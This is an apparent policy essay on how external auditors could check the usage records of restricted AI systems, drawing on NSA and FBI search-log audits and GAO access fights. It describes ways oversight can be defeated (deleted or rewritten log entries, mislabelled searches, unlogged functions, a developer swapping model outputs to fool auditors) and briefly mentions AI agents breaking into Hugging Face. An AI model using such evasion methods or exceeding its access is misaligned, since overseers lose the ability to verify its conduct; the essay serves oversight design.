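# External auditors' access to the usage records of a restricted AI system

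## What an auditor must check, and why usage records are hazardous

A restricted AI system is an AI model that only a small approved group may use, because of what it could help people do. Its custodian is the company, agency or group that holds it and decides who uses it. In an external audit, people who do not answer to the custodian examine what users have asked the system to do. They check the custodian's conduct and report to someone else, such as a legislature, a regulator or the public.

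The auditor's main evidence is the usage record, which stores who used the system, when, what they asked, and what it answered or did. A system dangerous enough to restrict has probably given some dangerous answers, and the record contains them word for word. Hazardous content is text in a usage record that could itself help someone cause serious harm. Unlike a bank examiner reading a loan book, an auditor reading these records may learn how to make something dangerous.

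### A machine that answers scientific questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part, the world model, generates theories to account for observed data. The other part, an inference machine, takes a question and estimates how probable an answer is, given those theories. The design addresses the risk that an AI might acquire goals of its own and escape human control. It does little about the people asking the questions, and Bengio and colleagues write that "further measures are needed to prevent misuse". In July 2026, LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, likewise wrote in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* that the system's formal safety case does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse.

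The misuse that Bengio and colleagues describe takes many queries. Someone asks how to reach a goal, such as building a dangerous new weapon, carries out the suggested step, feeds the result back in and asks again. Repeating this can turn a machine that only answers questions into one that pursues a goal. Few of the queries may look alarming on their own, so an auditor who reads single records out of order could miss the misuse. The auditor must be able to follow one person's queries in sequence over time.

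The auditor also cannot ask the system what happened. Bengio and colleagues want every query to start with no memory of earlier ones, because lasting memory could help make the system behave like an agent. The custodian must therefore keep the usage record separately, in ordinary software run by ordinary administrators. The same design should make identical queries produce identical results, so an auditor with the right version of the model could rerun a recorded question and compare the answers. This would expose a doctored answer but would not detect a deleted question, and each rerun would produce another copy of the hazardous answer.

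### Restriction in current practice

The Scientist AI is still a research plan, but companies already restrict other systems. OpenAI offers its model for biology and drug discovery only to organisations that pass a safety review, and they must limit access to approved users (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Anthropic similarly opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified government security teams for cyber defence (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix*, 2026).

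The tightest restriction on an AI system is not releasing it at all. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of its models. Outsiders have no obvious way to check this internal use.

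For example, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and declined to publish their methods or exact discovery timelines. The usage records of those tests presumably contain much of the mathematics.

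*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Someone with trustworthy usage logs could quickly determine whether a lab had paused, but for now, VandeHei writes, the labs "police themselves".

### Complete, unaltered, permitted

Suppose a custodian runs a question-answering system of this kind for 200 staff, who make 1,000,000 queries in a year, or about twenty per person each working day, and that ten of those queries are improper. At a minute per record, eight people could read every record in a little over a year. The custodian could afford that, but eight more people would have read every dangerous answer the system gave. Reading a random sample of 1,000 records would expose them to far fewer dangerous answers, but the sample would miss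 all ten improper queries about 99% of the time.

Before reading the records, the auditor needs to know whether they include all use of the system. If the custodian deletes the ten improper queries, the auditor receives 999,990 genuine records of permitted use and will find nothing wrong, however carefully they read. The auditor therefore needs to compare the log with other evidence of activity that the custodian does not control, such as computing time consumed or building entry records.

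Records also go missing for legitimate reasons. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from June 2026 the company kept prompts and outputs for 30 days, including those of business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. An auditor who came once a year under a 30-day rule would find about 82,000 of the million records and, on average, fewer than one of the ten improper ones. Customers disliked even 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced that the data would move to cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reported that by November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. This is good for customers' privacy, but it means that the user holds the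 record of its own use.

An auditor must separately check the records' integrity, meaning whether they are unaltered since the events they describe. An administrator could rewrite the ten improper queries as harmless ones without changing the count of 1,000,000. The usual defence is a tamper-evident log, which lets anyone holding an earlier fingerprint of the log detect later changes or deletions. It cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

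*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studies a closely related trick, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. For detectors trained on 1,500 small classifiers, access to the models' internal layers was decisive for catching the swap. Small classifiers differ greatly from the logs of a frontier model, and an auditor of past use does not send live queries, but the result is still a reason not to accept an output on the custodian's word.

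The auditor must also determine whether each use was permitted, which requires a written rule. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, adopts a definition of an audit as an evaluation against claims, expectations or standards. Without one of these, the auditor has only an opinion about which queries seem unwise, which the custodian can dispute.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes a rule that an auditor can check queries against. The company changed its policy to prevent new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. But Anthropic and OpenAI also test their own models' cryptographic abilities before release, and a tester's query may match, word for word, that of an employee hoping to sell an attack, so a list of forbidden subjects cannot distinguish the two. A usable rule would have to state who may ask, for what purpose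 and with whose approval, and it would need a date so that nobody could add the permission afterwards. Some conditions are easier to check than others, as the terms for GPT-Rosalind show. An auditor can use a list of accounts to determine whether a user was approved, but two honest biologists could disagree about whether a query served "legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit".

The ten queries are improper only under the rule, so a custodian free to rewrite the rule can reduce the number to zero without altering the log. Even finding all ten changes nothing by itself because, as Diakopoulos stresses, audits produce information that others must act on.

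### How an audit can leak

Leaks through an auditor's memory are the hardest to prevent. A cleared auditor, one who has passed vetting and is legally bound to secrecy, can return every document and still remember the ideas in them, some of which are short. Someone who reads that a particular method works against a particular cipher has learned most of what years of research would have taught them, and may find it hard not to use that knowledge later, even with honest intentions.

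A more familiar danger is that an audit tends to create copies of the records, such as an export for the auditor, working files and backups, and each copy is another opportunity for theft. According to VandeHei, one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the labs' cryptographic work. A small audit office might well be easier to break into than a lab.

The published report can also give away sensitive information, since it has to disclose something for outsiders to learn anything, and even a careful sentence can reveal a good deal. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and had no connection with Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. This reassured the public, but it also showed rivals where they didn't need to look. Such worries are one reason companies ask for a redaction right, the contractual power to remove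 information from the auditor's report. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI held this right over the outside investigation of its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face.

An audit report can reveal a line of research through usage patterns, even if it contains no hazardous content. This is presumably why the two companies withheld even their dates. Suppose the auditor of the 200 staff publishes only monthly query counts for each team. If a six-person chemistry team goes from 2,500 queries a month to 12,000 in March and stays there, a competitor can guess that the team found something in March, and can guess what it was from the members' earlier papers. That may be more useful to a competitor deciding where to focus its own research than any single answer in the log.

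### Vet the reader, control the room, or let a machine read

Institutions that hold secrets have mostly responded in one of three ways. The first is to admit only auditors with security clearances and threaten them with prosecution if they disclose what they read. This deters careless and corrupt auditors, but it gives whoever grants the clearances some influence over the choice of auditor. The second is to have auditors read the records on the custodian's premises, on machines that block copying, and to inspect their notes before they leave. This prevents most theft of copies. Under both methods, auditors can still remember what they read.

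Or they can have software read the records and report a limited result, such as pass or fail, or a count of improper queries. Nuclear inspectors have worked on similar devices for warheads, and secure enclaves, parts of a processor designed to keep their contents hidden from the machine's operator, offer something similar for data. Software can check a million records without anyone having to see the AI's answers. But it has to recognise improper queries, including one that is improper only as the ninth step of a sequence, and an auditor who receives only a count of ten can't judge whether the software identified them correctly. Limited results can also reveal more when combined. An auditor who is allowed to request a count for every team in every week can rebuild the revealing table from the chemistry example.

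In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest combining these methods by showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement, and using AI to summarise or analyse whatever is too sensitive to share directly. The public would get a summarised or redacted report, while boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one.

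The custodian is the natural choice to operate the protections because it owns the building, employs the people who run the logging software, and knows better than anyone which text is hazardous, but it may also be the suspect. If the ten improper queries came from a junior chemist, the custodian probably wants them found, and its guards and locked rooms help the auditor. If they came from the director, the director's employees decide which records survive, which machine the auditor uses, and which paragraphs are removed from the report. They can also refuse any awkward request by saying that the material is too dangerous to show. Sometimes that will be true, but an auditor who cannot see the material cannot tell when.

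Giving the controls to a government agency or to the auditor takes them away from the suspect, but it also puts the hazardous content in a second place, under people who may need auditing themselves. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the audited company only at the highest level. They judge the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and they place the best current practice at the lowest.

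## Inspectors general and the search logs of the NSA and FBI

US intelligence agencies have checked on the users of secret and powerful systems for decades. Their employees search databases of intercepted messages by name, telephone number or email address, and a curious or malicious employee could look up almost anyone. Officials with security clearances review the search logs afterwards. The audits with a long public record are those of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which searches some of what the government intercepts.

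### Inspectors general and the need to know

An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from inside it, with a separate staff. *Report to Congress on Implementation of Section 1001* (2025), from the Department of Justice (DOJ) Office of the Inspector General, describes the office as "an independent entity within DOJ". The office reports to both Congress and the attorney general, who heads the department. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. Until 2014, the NSA's director chose its inspector general.

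Executive Order 13526, which governs classified information, requires an auditor to have a security clearance and sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading classified records. The government grants the clearance after a background investigation. Even an auditor with a top secret clearance must also have a "need to know", which means that an official, usually whoever holds the information, has decided that the auditor needs it for their work.

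Showing records only to people who need them limits leaks, but it also allows a custodian with something to hide to decide that its auditor doesn't need them. The Inspector General Act of 1978 therefore gives inspectors general a legal right to their own department's records. As an exception, the attorney general can halt an inquiry by the Justice Department's inspector general to protect sensitive intelligence information, but must give written reasons, which go to Congress.

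### Twelve misuse cases at the NSA

In August 2013, Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA's inspector general about deliberate misuse of the agency's surveillance systems. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) reported twelve substantiated cases since the start of 2003 and two open investigations. Most of the twelve cases involved a spouse, a lover or a former lover.

| How the case came to light | What the employee did | Time until discovery |
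|---|---|---|
| Admission before a polygraph | Searched for a girlfriend's number, 2004 | About seven years |
| Polygraph and interview before retirement | Tapped a girlfriend's phone for a month, 2003 | About two years |
| Polygraph | Accessed the communications of two foreigners | Not given |
| Employee's own report | Tapped a number from her husband's phone, 2004 | Same year |
| Admission during an unrelated investigation | Tapped a boyfriend and other acquaintances, 2011 | Same year |
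| A woman's suspicions, which a colleague reported | Tapped nine women's numbers, about 1998 to 2003 | About five years |
| Log review | Searched for a former girlfriend's six email addresses, 2005 | Four days |
| Log review | Looked up a surveillance target's relative in the US, 2008 | Same year |
| Log review | Searched for his wife's communications, 2009 | Same year |
| Log review | Searched a country's phone numbers to practise its language, 2009 | Same year |
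| Not given | Targeted three women, 2001 to 2003 | Not given |
| Not given (the NSA's compliance office reported it) | Searched repeatedly for a girlfriend's number, 2005 to 2006 | About a year or less |

Log reviews uncovered four of the twelve cases, and admissions and polygraphs uncovered five. When log reviews worked, they found the misuse quickly. In the 2005 case, the employee ran the searches on his first day of access, and reviewers at his site found them four days later. The employee who looked up his girlfriend in 2004 did not disclose it until 2011, when he was due to take a polygraph.

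The four cases found through log reviews all involved people searching for messages that the NSA had already collected. In five other cases, employees ordered the system to start collecting someone's communications, a more serious abuse, and the inspector general did not credit a log review with finding any of them. One man listened to women's calls for about five years, until one of the women grew suspicious and told another government employee. The NSA may have reviewed its search logs more carefully than its orders for new collection, or its reviews may have improved over time, since the four cases they found all date from 2005 or later.

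The custodian's own reviewers found the four cases in the logs and notified the inspector general, who then investigated. In at least two cases, the log review took place at the employee's own site or unit. NSA Office of the Inspector General (2012) told a senator that its own reviews of collection, processing and reporting took place at least quarterly.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from this list, because it contains only employees who were caught. It suggests, though, that an organisation relying on logs alone would have missed several of them. The NSA could also polygraph its employees, which US law forbids most private employers from doing. Seven of the twelve employees retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them.

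### The rule for FBI searches

The FBI's audits are larger and much better documented. They concern Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the government could compel US communications companies, without a court order for each target, to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. Americans write to foreigners, so the government also collected many Americans' messages. FBI employees can search the collected messages for an American by name, telephone number or email address.

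The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) sets out the three-part rule for these searches. The employee must be looking for foreign intelligence information, must have specific facts suggesting that the search is reasonably likely to find some, and must choose search terms that do not return a lot of unrelated material. Since April 2024 the FBI has not been allowed to search solely for evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as threats to life.

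Before searching for an American, an FBI employee must write down the supporting facts and normally get a lawyer's approval. Searches for elected officials, candidates, political organisations or journalists also need the FBI deputy director's approval. The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024, which imposed or codified these conditions, also requires a record of the search term, the date, the employee and the written reason.

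The rule depends mostly on what the employee knew before searching, so a reviewer can usually apply it without reading the messages that the search returned. A custodian of a restricted AI system could similarly require every user to record a reason and an approval before asking a question. An auditor could then check many of the questions without seeing any of the answers, although some questions would still be hazardous to read.

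### How the Justice Department reviews a search

The reviewers are lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division. They work outside the FBI, but the FBI is part of the same department and also answers to the attorney general. The lawyers must report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and reviews the FBI's search rules each year.

Before each search, the FBI employee whose searches are subject to audit labels the term as relating to an American or not. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit, within 180 days, every search labelled as relating to an American. Its lawyers read samples of the rest.

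The lawyers have no direct access to the FBI's two search systems. Each week the FBI sends them logs from both, and they start reviewing the previous week's searches about Americans. They consult a worksheet kept by the FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which reviews the same searches and collects the approval forms. If something is missing, the lawyers email the employee or the employee's office lawyer.

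For searches labelled as foreign, the division drew one random sample of 498 from across the FBI in the year after the law passed. It also examined 10,667 searches from 18 field offices and one headquarters division, each over 60 to 90 days. In these reviews, the lawyers send questionnaires and interview employees and supervisors about particular searches. They planned to visit the four largest offices every other year and the others every three or four years.

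When the lawyers think a search broke the rule, they consult the FBI's lawyers and then notify the court in writing. Congress receives reports of the violations twice a year.

The label is a weak point because an employee can avoid the full audit by labelling a search for an American as foreign, which moves it into the group that the lawyers only sample. The sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use gives the odds of getting caught. In their samples, the lawyers found 66 searches for Americans mislabelled as foreign, about 0.6% of the foreign-labelled searches they read. One employee following outdated guidance made 37 of them. But the FBI found that another employee had mislabelled a search to see the results without writing a reason. It has since changed its software to require the reason before the search runs.

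### Why the error counts fell

For several years after 2008, the lawyers found no significant problems in their audits, but from about 2016 they found more and more improper searches. Many came from batch jobs, in which an employee runs a long list of names with a single justification, so one bad decision can produce thousands of violations. One batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and another covered people arrested during the protests of summer 2020.

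The surveillance court relied on the department's reports of these errors. In 2018 it found that the FBI's practice violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. In November 2020 it concluded that the failures were "more pervasive than was previously believed", and in September 2021 it called them "substantial and persistent". The lawyers counted tens of thousands of improper searches from batch jobs between 2019 and 2021, and more than 60,000 mislabelled searches in 2021. They identified several thousand improper searches in 2022 and 2023 combined.

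The error rate also fell. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, about 9.4% of the searches the lawyers reviewed in 2021 failed the three-part rule, compared with 3.1% in 2022 and under 1% in the year from April 2024. In that last year, the lawyers reviewed about 9,089 searches labelled as American and found 127 violations. Of these, 68 failed the three-part rule: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because the employee had not narrowed the search properly, and 18 because the employee had too few facts to justify it. Most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval. The government's fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) gives a similar compliance rate of 98.9%.

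The FBI's internal auditors found the same trend in their own samples, which also included searches of material collected under other parts of the surveillance act. In those samples, 18% of 2,159 searches from 2020 and early 2021 broke the rule, compared with 4% of 558 searches from mid-2021 to early 2022.

The audits probably contributed to this. They showed what was causing the errors, and the FBI fixed those causes. Until 2021, searches included Section 702 data by default, which led employees to search it without realising. The FBI changed the default that year and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs. It extended that requirement to all batch jobs in September 2023, and the lawyers, who review every batch job, have since found only two batch searches that broke the rule. But the most effective fixes came about five years after the first bad audits, and they took several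 rebukes from the court and orders from the department's leadership.

The FBI's searches for Americans also fell sharply, from nearly three million in the year to November 2021, a total inflated by one large hacking investigation, to 5,518 in the year to November 2024. *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) reports 7,413 searches the following year, citing an FBI letter obtained by Nextgov/FCW. Much of the decline came from ending accidental searches. However, some FBI employees told the inspector general that colleagues were avoiding legitimate searches because of the paperwork and the risk of "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. Neither the FBI nor anyone else had analysed how often this happened.

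### What the audits could miss

The inspector general's October 2025 report relies on the National Security Division's decisions for its count of 127 violations, so it does not independently confirm the low error rate. Congress ordered the review, and the inspector general's staff interviewed 26 people, read court filings and internal documents, and watched demonstrations of the search systems, but they did not judge any individual searches. Rereading even a few hundred of the 9,089 searches would have tested the judgement of the division's lawyers.

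That judgement has been disputed. In 2022 the inspector general reported that the FBI and the division often disagreed about basic definitions and that poor communication delayed reports to the court, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group (EPIC, 2022). The court also doubted the department's report that the FBI had gone three months without searching for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime, writing that this "strains credulity".

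The audits have found very little deliberate misconduct. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI ruled on more than 800 matters involving improper searches. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. This may mean that FBI employees rarely abuse the system, or that reviewers miss abuse, because an employee with a bad motive can write a plausible reason for a search and a reviewer reading it months later may have little cause to doubt it. At the NSA, the woman who tapped her boyfriend said that she routinely entered foreigners' numbers to make sure she wasn't talking to "shady characters". Investigators learned of her conduct because she mentioned it while they were looking into something else.

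### Searches missing from the log

The most serious failure involved searches that the FBI had never recorded. Its main search system had an "advanced filter function" that let an employee select a telephone number or email address under surveillance, see a list of the people who had communicated with it, and pick one to read that person's messages. Some of those people were probably American. The software did not treat picking a name as a search, so it required no reason or approval and kept no record of each use.

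The National Security Division learned of the filter in about August 2024. Its lawyers have found rule-breaking functions before by watching FBI employees use the system during reviews and training, and the logs could not have revealed this one. After studying the filter, the lawyers concluded that each use was a search under the law. At their direction, the FBI switched it off in early 2025, changed it to record each use and ask the usual questions, and later switched it back on.

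The past uses could not be recovered. The division estimated that "most, but not necessarily all" would have passed the three-part rule if the original search did, because the filter only narrowed results the employee already had. This estimate is plausible, but nobody can check it. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute that wants tighter limits on surveillance, pointed out in testimony to Congress that the number of these searches and their error rate remain unknown. The 98.6% compliance rate for that year covers only the searches the software recorded.

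The gap arose when somebody designed the software and decided, perhaps without much thought, which actions counted as a search. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed it, because every entry was intact. Developers of a restricted AI system will face similar choices. They might log each question a user types but not a request to regenerate the answer, a search through colleagues' saved conversations, or the thousands of queries a program sends on the user's behalf. An auditor should therefore watch people use the system and try its functions before trusting the log.

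On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court approved Section 702 surveillance for another year. The American Prospect (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that the judge had also objected to tools that agencies use to sift the raw messages. According to the Brennan Center (2026), the court reportedly found that the FBI was using a second, similar filter without tracking or auditing the searches. If so, the FBI corrected one function in 2025 but either did not find the other or did not recognise that it had the same problem.

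The public still cannot read the ruling. The law requires the government to declassify significant opinions of the court within 180 days, and Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported that this deadline passed on 13 September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the administration is breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, and EPIC has sued for the document. The executive branch, whose searches the judge criticised, has controlled when the public may read the ruling.

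Section 702 lapsed during the dispute. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that the provision was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, but that existing orders remain in force until they expire and the court keeps its oversight role. Surveillance can so continue until March 2027 under the same ruling that the public cannot see. Members of Congress have been trying to restore the law in the session after the November elections.

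### Who can dismiss the auditor

The president can dismiss an inspector general, but the Inspector General Act requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general by email without giving Congress either. Eight of them sued, including Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general and previously the NSA's. In September 2025, in *Storch v. Hegseth*, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful, but she declined to reinstate the inspectors general because the president could give proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

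The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, was not among those dismissed, but he had left and an acting inspector general was in charge by the time the office completed its FBI review. The office gave the FBI and the department a draft to check for errors and to decide what was classified. The public version calls the FBI's main search system only "System 1". Dan Bongino, then the FBI's deputy director, declined to be interviewed. The inspector general chose not to compel him, mainly because Bongino had held the job for only about a month of the period under review.

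Even so, the office publicly criticised the FBI. It found that the FBI kept no record when the deputy director refused a request to search for a politician or journalist, and recommended that the FBI start keeping one, which would show who had made those requests. The FBI replied that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The inspector general published the reply, disagreed with it, and suggested that the deputy director's office could record the refusals in a spreadsheet.

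The FBI's internal auditors have less protection. In March 2025 they learned that their office would lose its assistant director and become part of the FBI's Inspection Division, and the assistant director resigned the next month. The unit that audits searches had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts. A government hiring freeze had interrupted efforts to fill them.

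The National Security Division therefore does most of the auditing. Its legal duty to audit every search labelled as concerning an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General had recommended that the division continue these audits after that duty ended, and the FBI said it would cooperate. Without the duty, however, an attorney general could reduce the audits to a sample.

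## Congressional auditors and investigators at secret agencies

The reviewers at the NSA, the FBI and the Justice Department all belong to the executive branch, and the president can dismiss an inspector general. Congress has its own auditors, whom the president cannot dismiss. Most of them work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and reports to Congress. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. Congressional committees also employ investigators. Investigators for the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reading the CIA's files on its secret prisons, using computers that the CIA ran.

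### GAO's right to records

GAO's powers come from section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*. Every agency must give the comptroller general the information he requires about its activities and finances, and he may inspect its records to get it. If an agency delays, he can write to its head, stating his authority and his reason for wanting the record. The agency head has 20 days to answer, and must describe anything withheld and explain why. After that, the comptroller general can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, the White House budget director, the agency head and Congress. Twenty days later he can sue, and the court can punish the agency if it disobeys a court order.

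GAO's power over private companies is narrower. It can subpoena a company's records only if a law or the company's own agreement gives it access. A government agency that bought the use of a restricted AI system from a private custodian would therefore be wise to write GAO's access into the contract.

GAO must keep an agency's records as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties as the agency's staff for leaking them. But GAO can't use that duty as a reason to withhold information from Congress.

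### Records that GAO cannot sue for

Section 716 bars a lawsuit in three situations. The first is when the record concerns activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when another law specifically exempts the record. The third is when the president or the budget director certifies that the record is of a kind that could be withheld from the public, such as internal deliberations or law enforcement files, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. Whoever certifies this must sign the certificate personally and explain it in full. In all three situations the agency must still cooperate, but it can easily neglect this duty because no court can enforce it.

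The U.S. Code's *Auditing expenditures approved without vouchers* sets separate rules for confidential spending. Some officials may account for money with a signed certificate instead of receipts. GAO may check whether such a payment was made and whether it was lawful. It can give the results only to the president or the agency head, unless a discrepancy remains unresolved, in which case it can also tell certain committees of Congress. The president can exempt payments for sensitive intelligence work from this review, and the law preserves the CIA director's older power to account for secret spending by certificate. The two congressional intelligence committees may review the spending that these provisions keep from GAO.

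The exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, protects decisions rather than secrets about sources. Under section 714 of the U.S. Code, GAO audits the Federal Reserve but may not examine its deliberations or actions on monetary policy, its dealings with foreign central banks, or internal discussions of either. Congress partly relaxed these limits in 2010, after the financial crisis, and GAO can now check whether the central bank's emergency lending programmes have sound controls and enough collateral, and whether they favour particular borrowers.

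GAO must at first leave those borrowers' names and the amounts they borrowed out of its reports, including those to Congress. It must publish the unredacted report one year after the lending programme ends, and by law a programme counts as ended no later than 24 months after its last loan. A similar rule could work for usage records that are sensitive for only a few years, which may include the names of a restricted system's users or the number of queries each team made. It would not work for records containing instructions for making a pathogen, because these would still be dangerous after the delay.

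### What Directive 114 changed

For decades the intelligence agencies mostly held that GAO had no authority to audit them. *Testimony Before the House of Representatives Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (McClanahan, 2022) traces this argument to a 1988 Justice Department opinion, which held that Congress had made its intelligence committees the only route to confidential intelligence information. In 2010 the House tried to confirm GAO's authority by law, and the White House threatened a veto. Gene Dodaro, then acting comptroller general, replied that the agencies' resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work, including work for the intelligence committees themselves. Congress settled for requiring the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access.

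Intelligence Community Directive 114, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, directs agencies to cooperate with the Government Accountability Office (GAO). It forbids blanket refusals and requires a written justification for each denial. Agencies may not withhold a record merely because the intelligence budget paid for the programme. GAO staff need security clearances and a need to know, and GAO can keep documents only in an accredited secure facility.

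Agencies generally may not give GAO information for an audit of "core" intelligence work, which covers collection, analysis, counterintelligence and funding. They may never give it information on sources, methods or covert action. The head of each agency decides which information falls into these categories, so the agency being audited interprets the limits of the audit. The usage records of an AI system that helped analysts or spies would very probably count as core.

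The directive lets GAO have finished intelligence reports and information about administration, and Dodaro testified in 2018 that GAO had managed to look at matters such as facilities. McClanahan, who runs a public-interest law firm and wants GAO's powers widened, therefore went too far in telling Congress that what remains "amounts to basically nothing". McClanahan is more persuasive about the CIA's own regulation. Under that regulation, when an intelligence committee asks GAO to obtain protected information, the CIA sends it to the committee instead of GAO. The committee's staff then have to analyse it, although, according to McClanahan, GAO has more employees with top-level clearances than the two intelligence committees have staff.

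### The lawsuit against the vice president

GAO first used its power to sue in February 2002, 22 years after Congress granted it, in a dispute over an energy task force rather than classified intelligence. Two Democratic congressmen had asked GAO to examine the task force, chaired by Vice President Dick Cheney, because they understood that political donors had attended some of its meetings. According to Bates in *Walker v. Cheney*, GAO asked who had attended which meetings, how the task force chose its guests and what it cost. Comptroller General David Walker later dropped his request for minutes and notes. Cheney's office supplied some expense records, denied that GAO had authority to investigate, and in July 2001 said it would hand over nothing more.

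Walker completed the statutory steps and then sued. The White House could have stopped the suit by certifying the records, but did not. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in December 2002 without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a concrete injury, and Walker had lost nothing personally. The judge thought any harm to Congress was too vague, because neither chamber nor any committee had issued a subpoena or authorised the suit.

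GAO (2003) disputed this in a press statement. It wrote that before it sued, two full committee chairs and two subcommittee chairs in the Senate had asked it to pursue the investigation, and that the ruling left private citizens better able than the comptroller general to enforce their rights to government information. It decided not to appeal because the case would take years and private litigants were already seeking much of the same material. It also stressed that its right to records was unaffected. That was true, but agencies had now seen that the first attempt to enforce the right had failed. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* warned that the decision could significantly limit GAO's leverage.

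In 2017 Congress amended section 716 to authorise such lawsuits again and to tell courts to treat the authorisation as still in force. This answers Bates's objection that a general power granted in 1980 did not show that the current Congress wanted the suit. It may not answer his other objection. Bates pointed out that the Supreme Court had turned away members of Congress even though a statute expressly gave them a right to sue. GAO would not know how much the amendment had helped until it sued again.

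### Refusals in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and told agencies to give its central office full access to their unclassified records and computer systems. Members of Congress asked GAO which systems DOGE's staff had used and whether they had followed the security rules. GAO's recent disputes concern these questions, which are much like those an auditor of a restricted AI system would ask.

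GAO could reach findings where agencies supplied enough evidence. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) cites an earlier audit, which found that Treasury's DOGE team had broad access to three payment systems, that security controls were incomplete, and that a team member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, GAO found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the systems it examined, but this finding covers only 16 April to 25 July 2025. GAO also left it to the board's inspector general to address a whistleblower's allegations of improper access, so a reader who saw only the headline result could mistake it for a broader clearance.

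The main report, from September 2026, took 18 months and covers six other agencies. Two of them, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not respond when GAO asked which systems DOGE staff could use. The other four reported that DOGE staff had access to more than 23 systems, but did not give GAO enough information to establish the extent of that access. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two agencies also challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

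The Department of Health and Human Services gave GAO many documents and detailed written answers but refused to provide screenshots or a walk-through of its systems, according to *Agencies won’t hand over records for an investigation into how DOGE*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. Judging by the emails, the department feared discrepancies between what it gave GAO and what it produced in court cases. GAO offered ways to protect the material, but a department lawyer replied that its position had not changed. The screenshots and walk-through would have let GAO check the written answers against the systems themselves. The department's fear is understandable from a lawyer's point of view, but a possible discrepancy is a good reason for an auditor to insist on that check.

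GAO had less success with the White House, where most of the DOGE personnel in a separate audit worked. GAO (2026) could not establish which of them had completed ethics training or financial disclosures, because the president's office did not respond to requests for the records. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that ten agencies gave GAO nothing for that audit. GAO compiled the names of nearly 150 people from court filings and other public sources.

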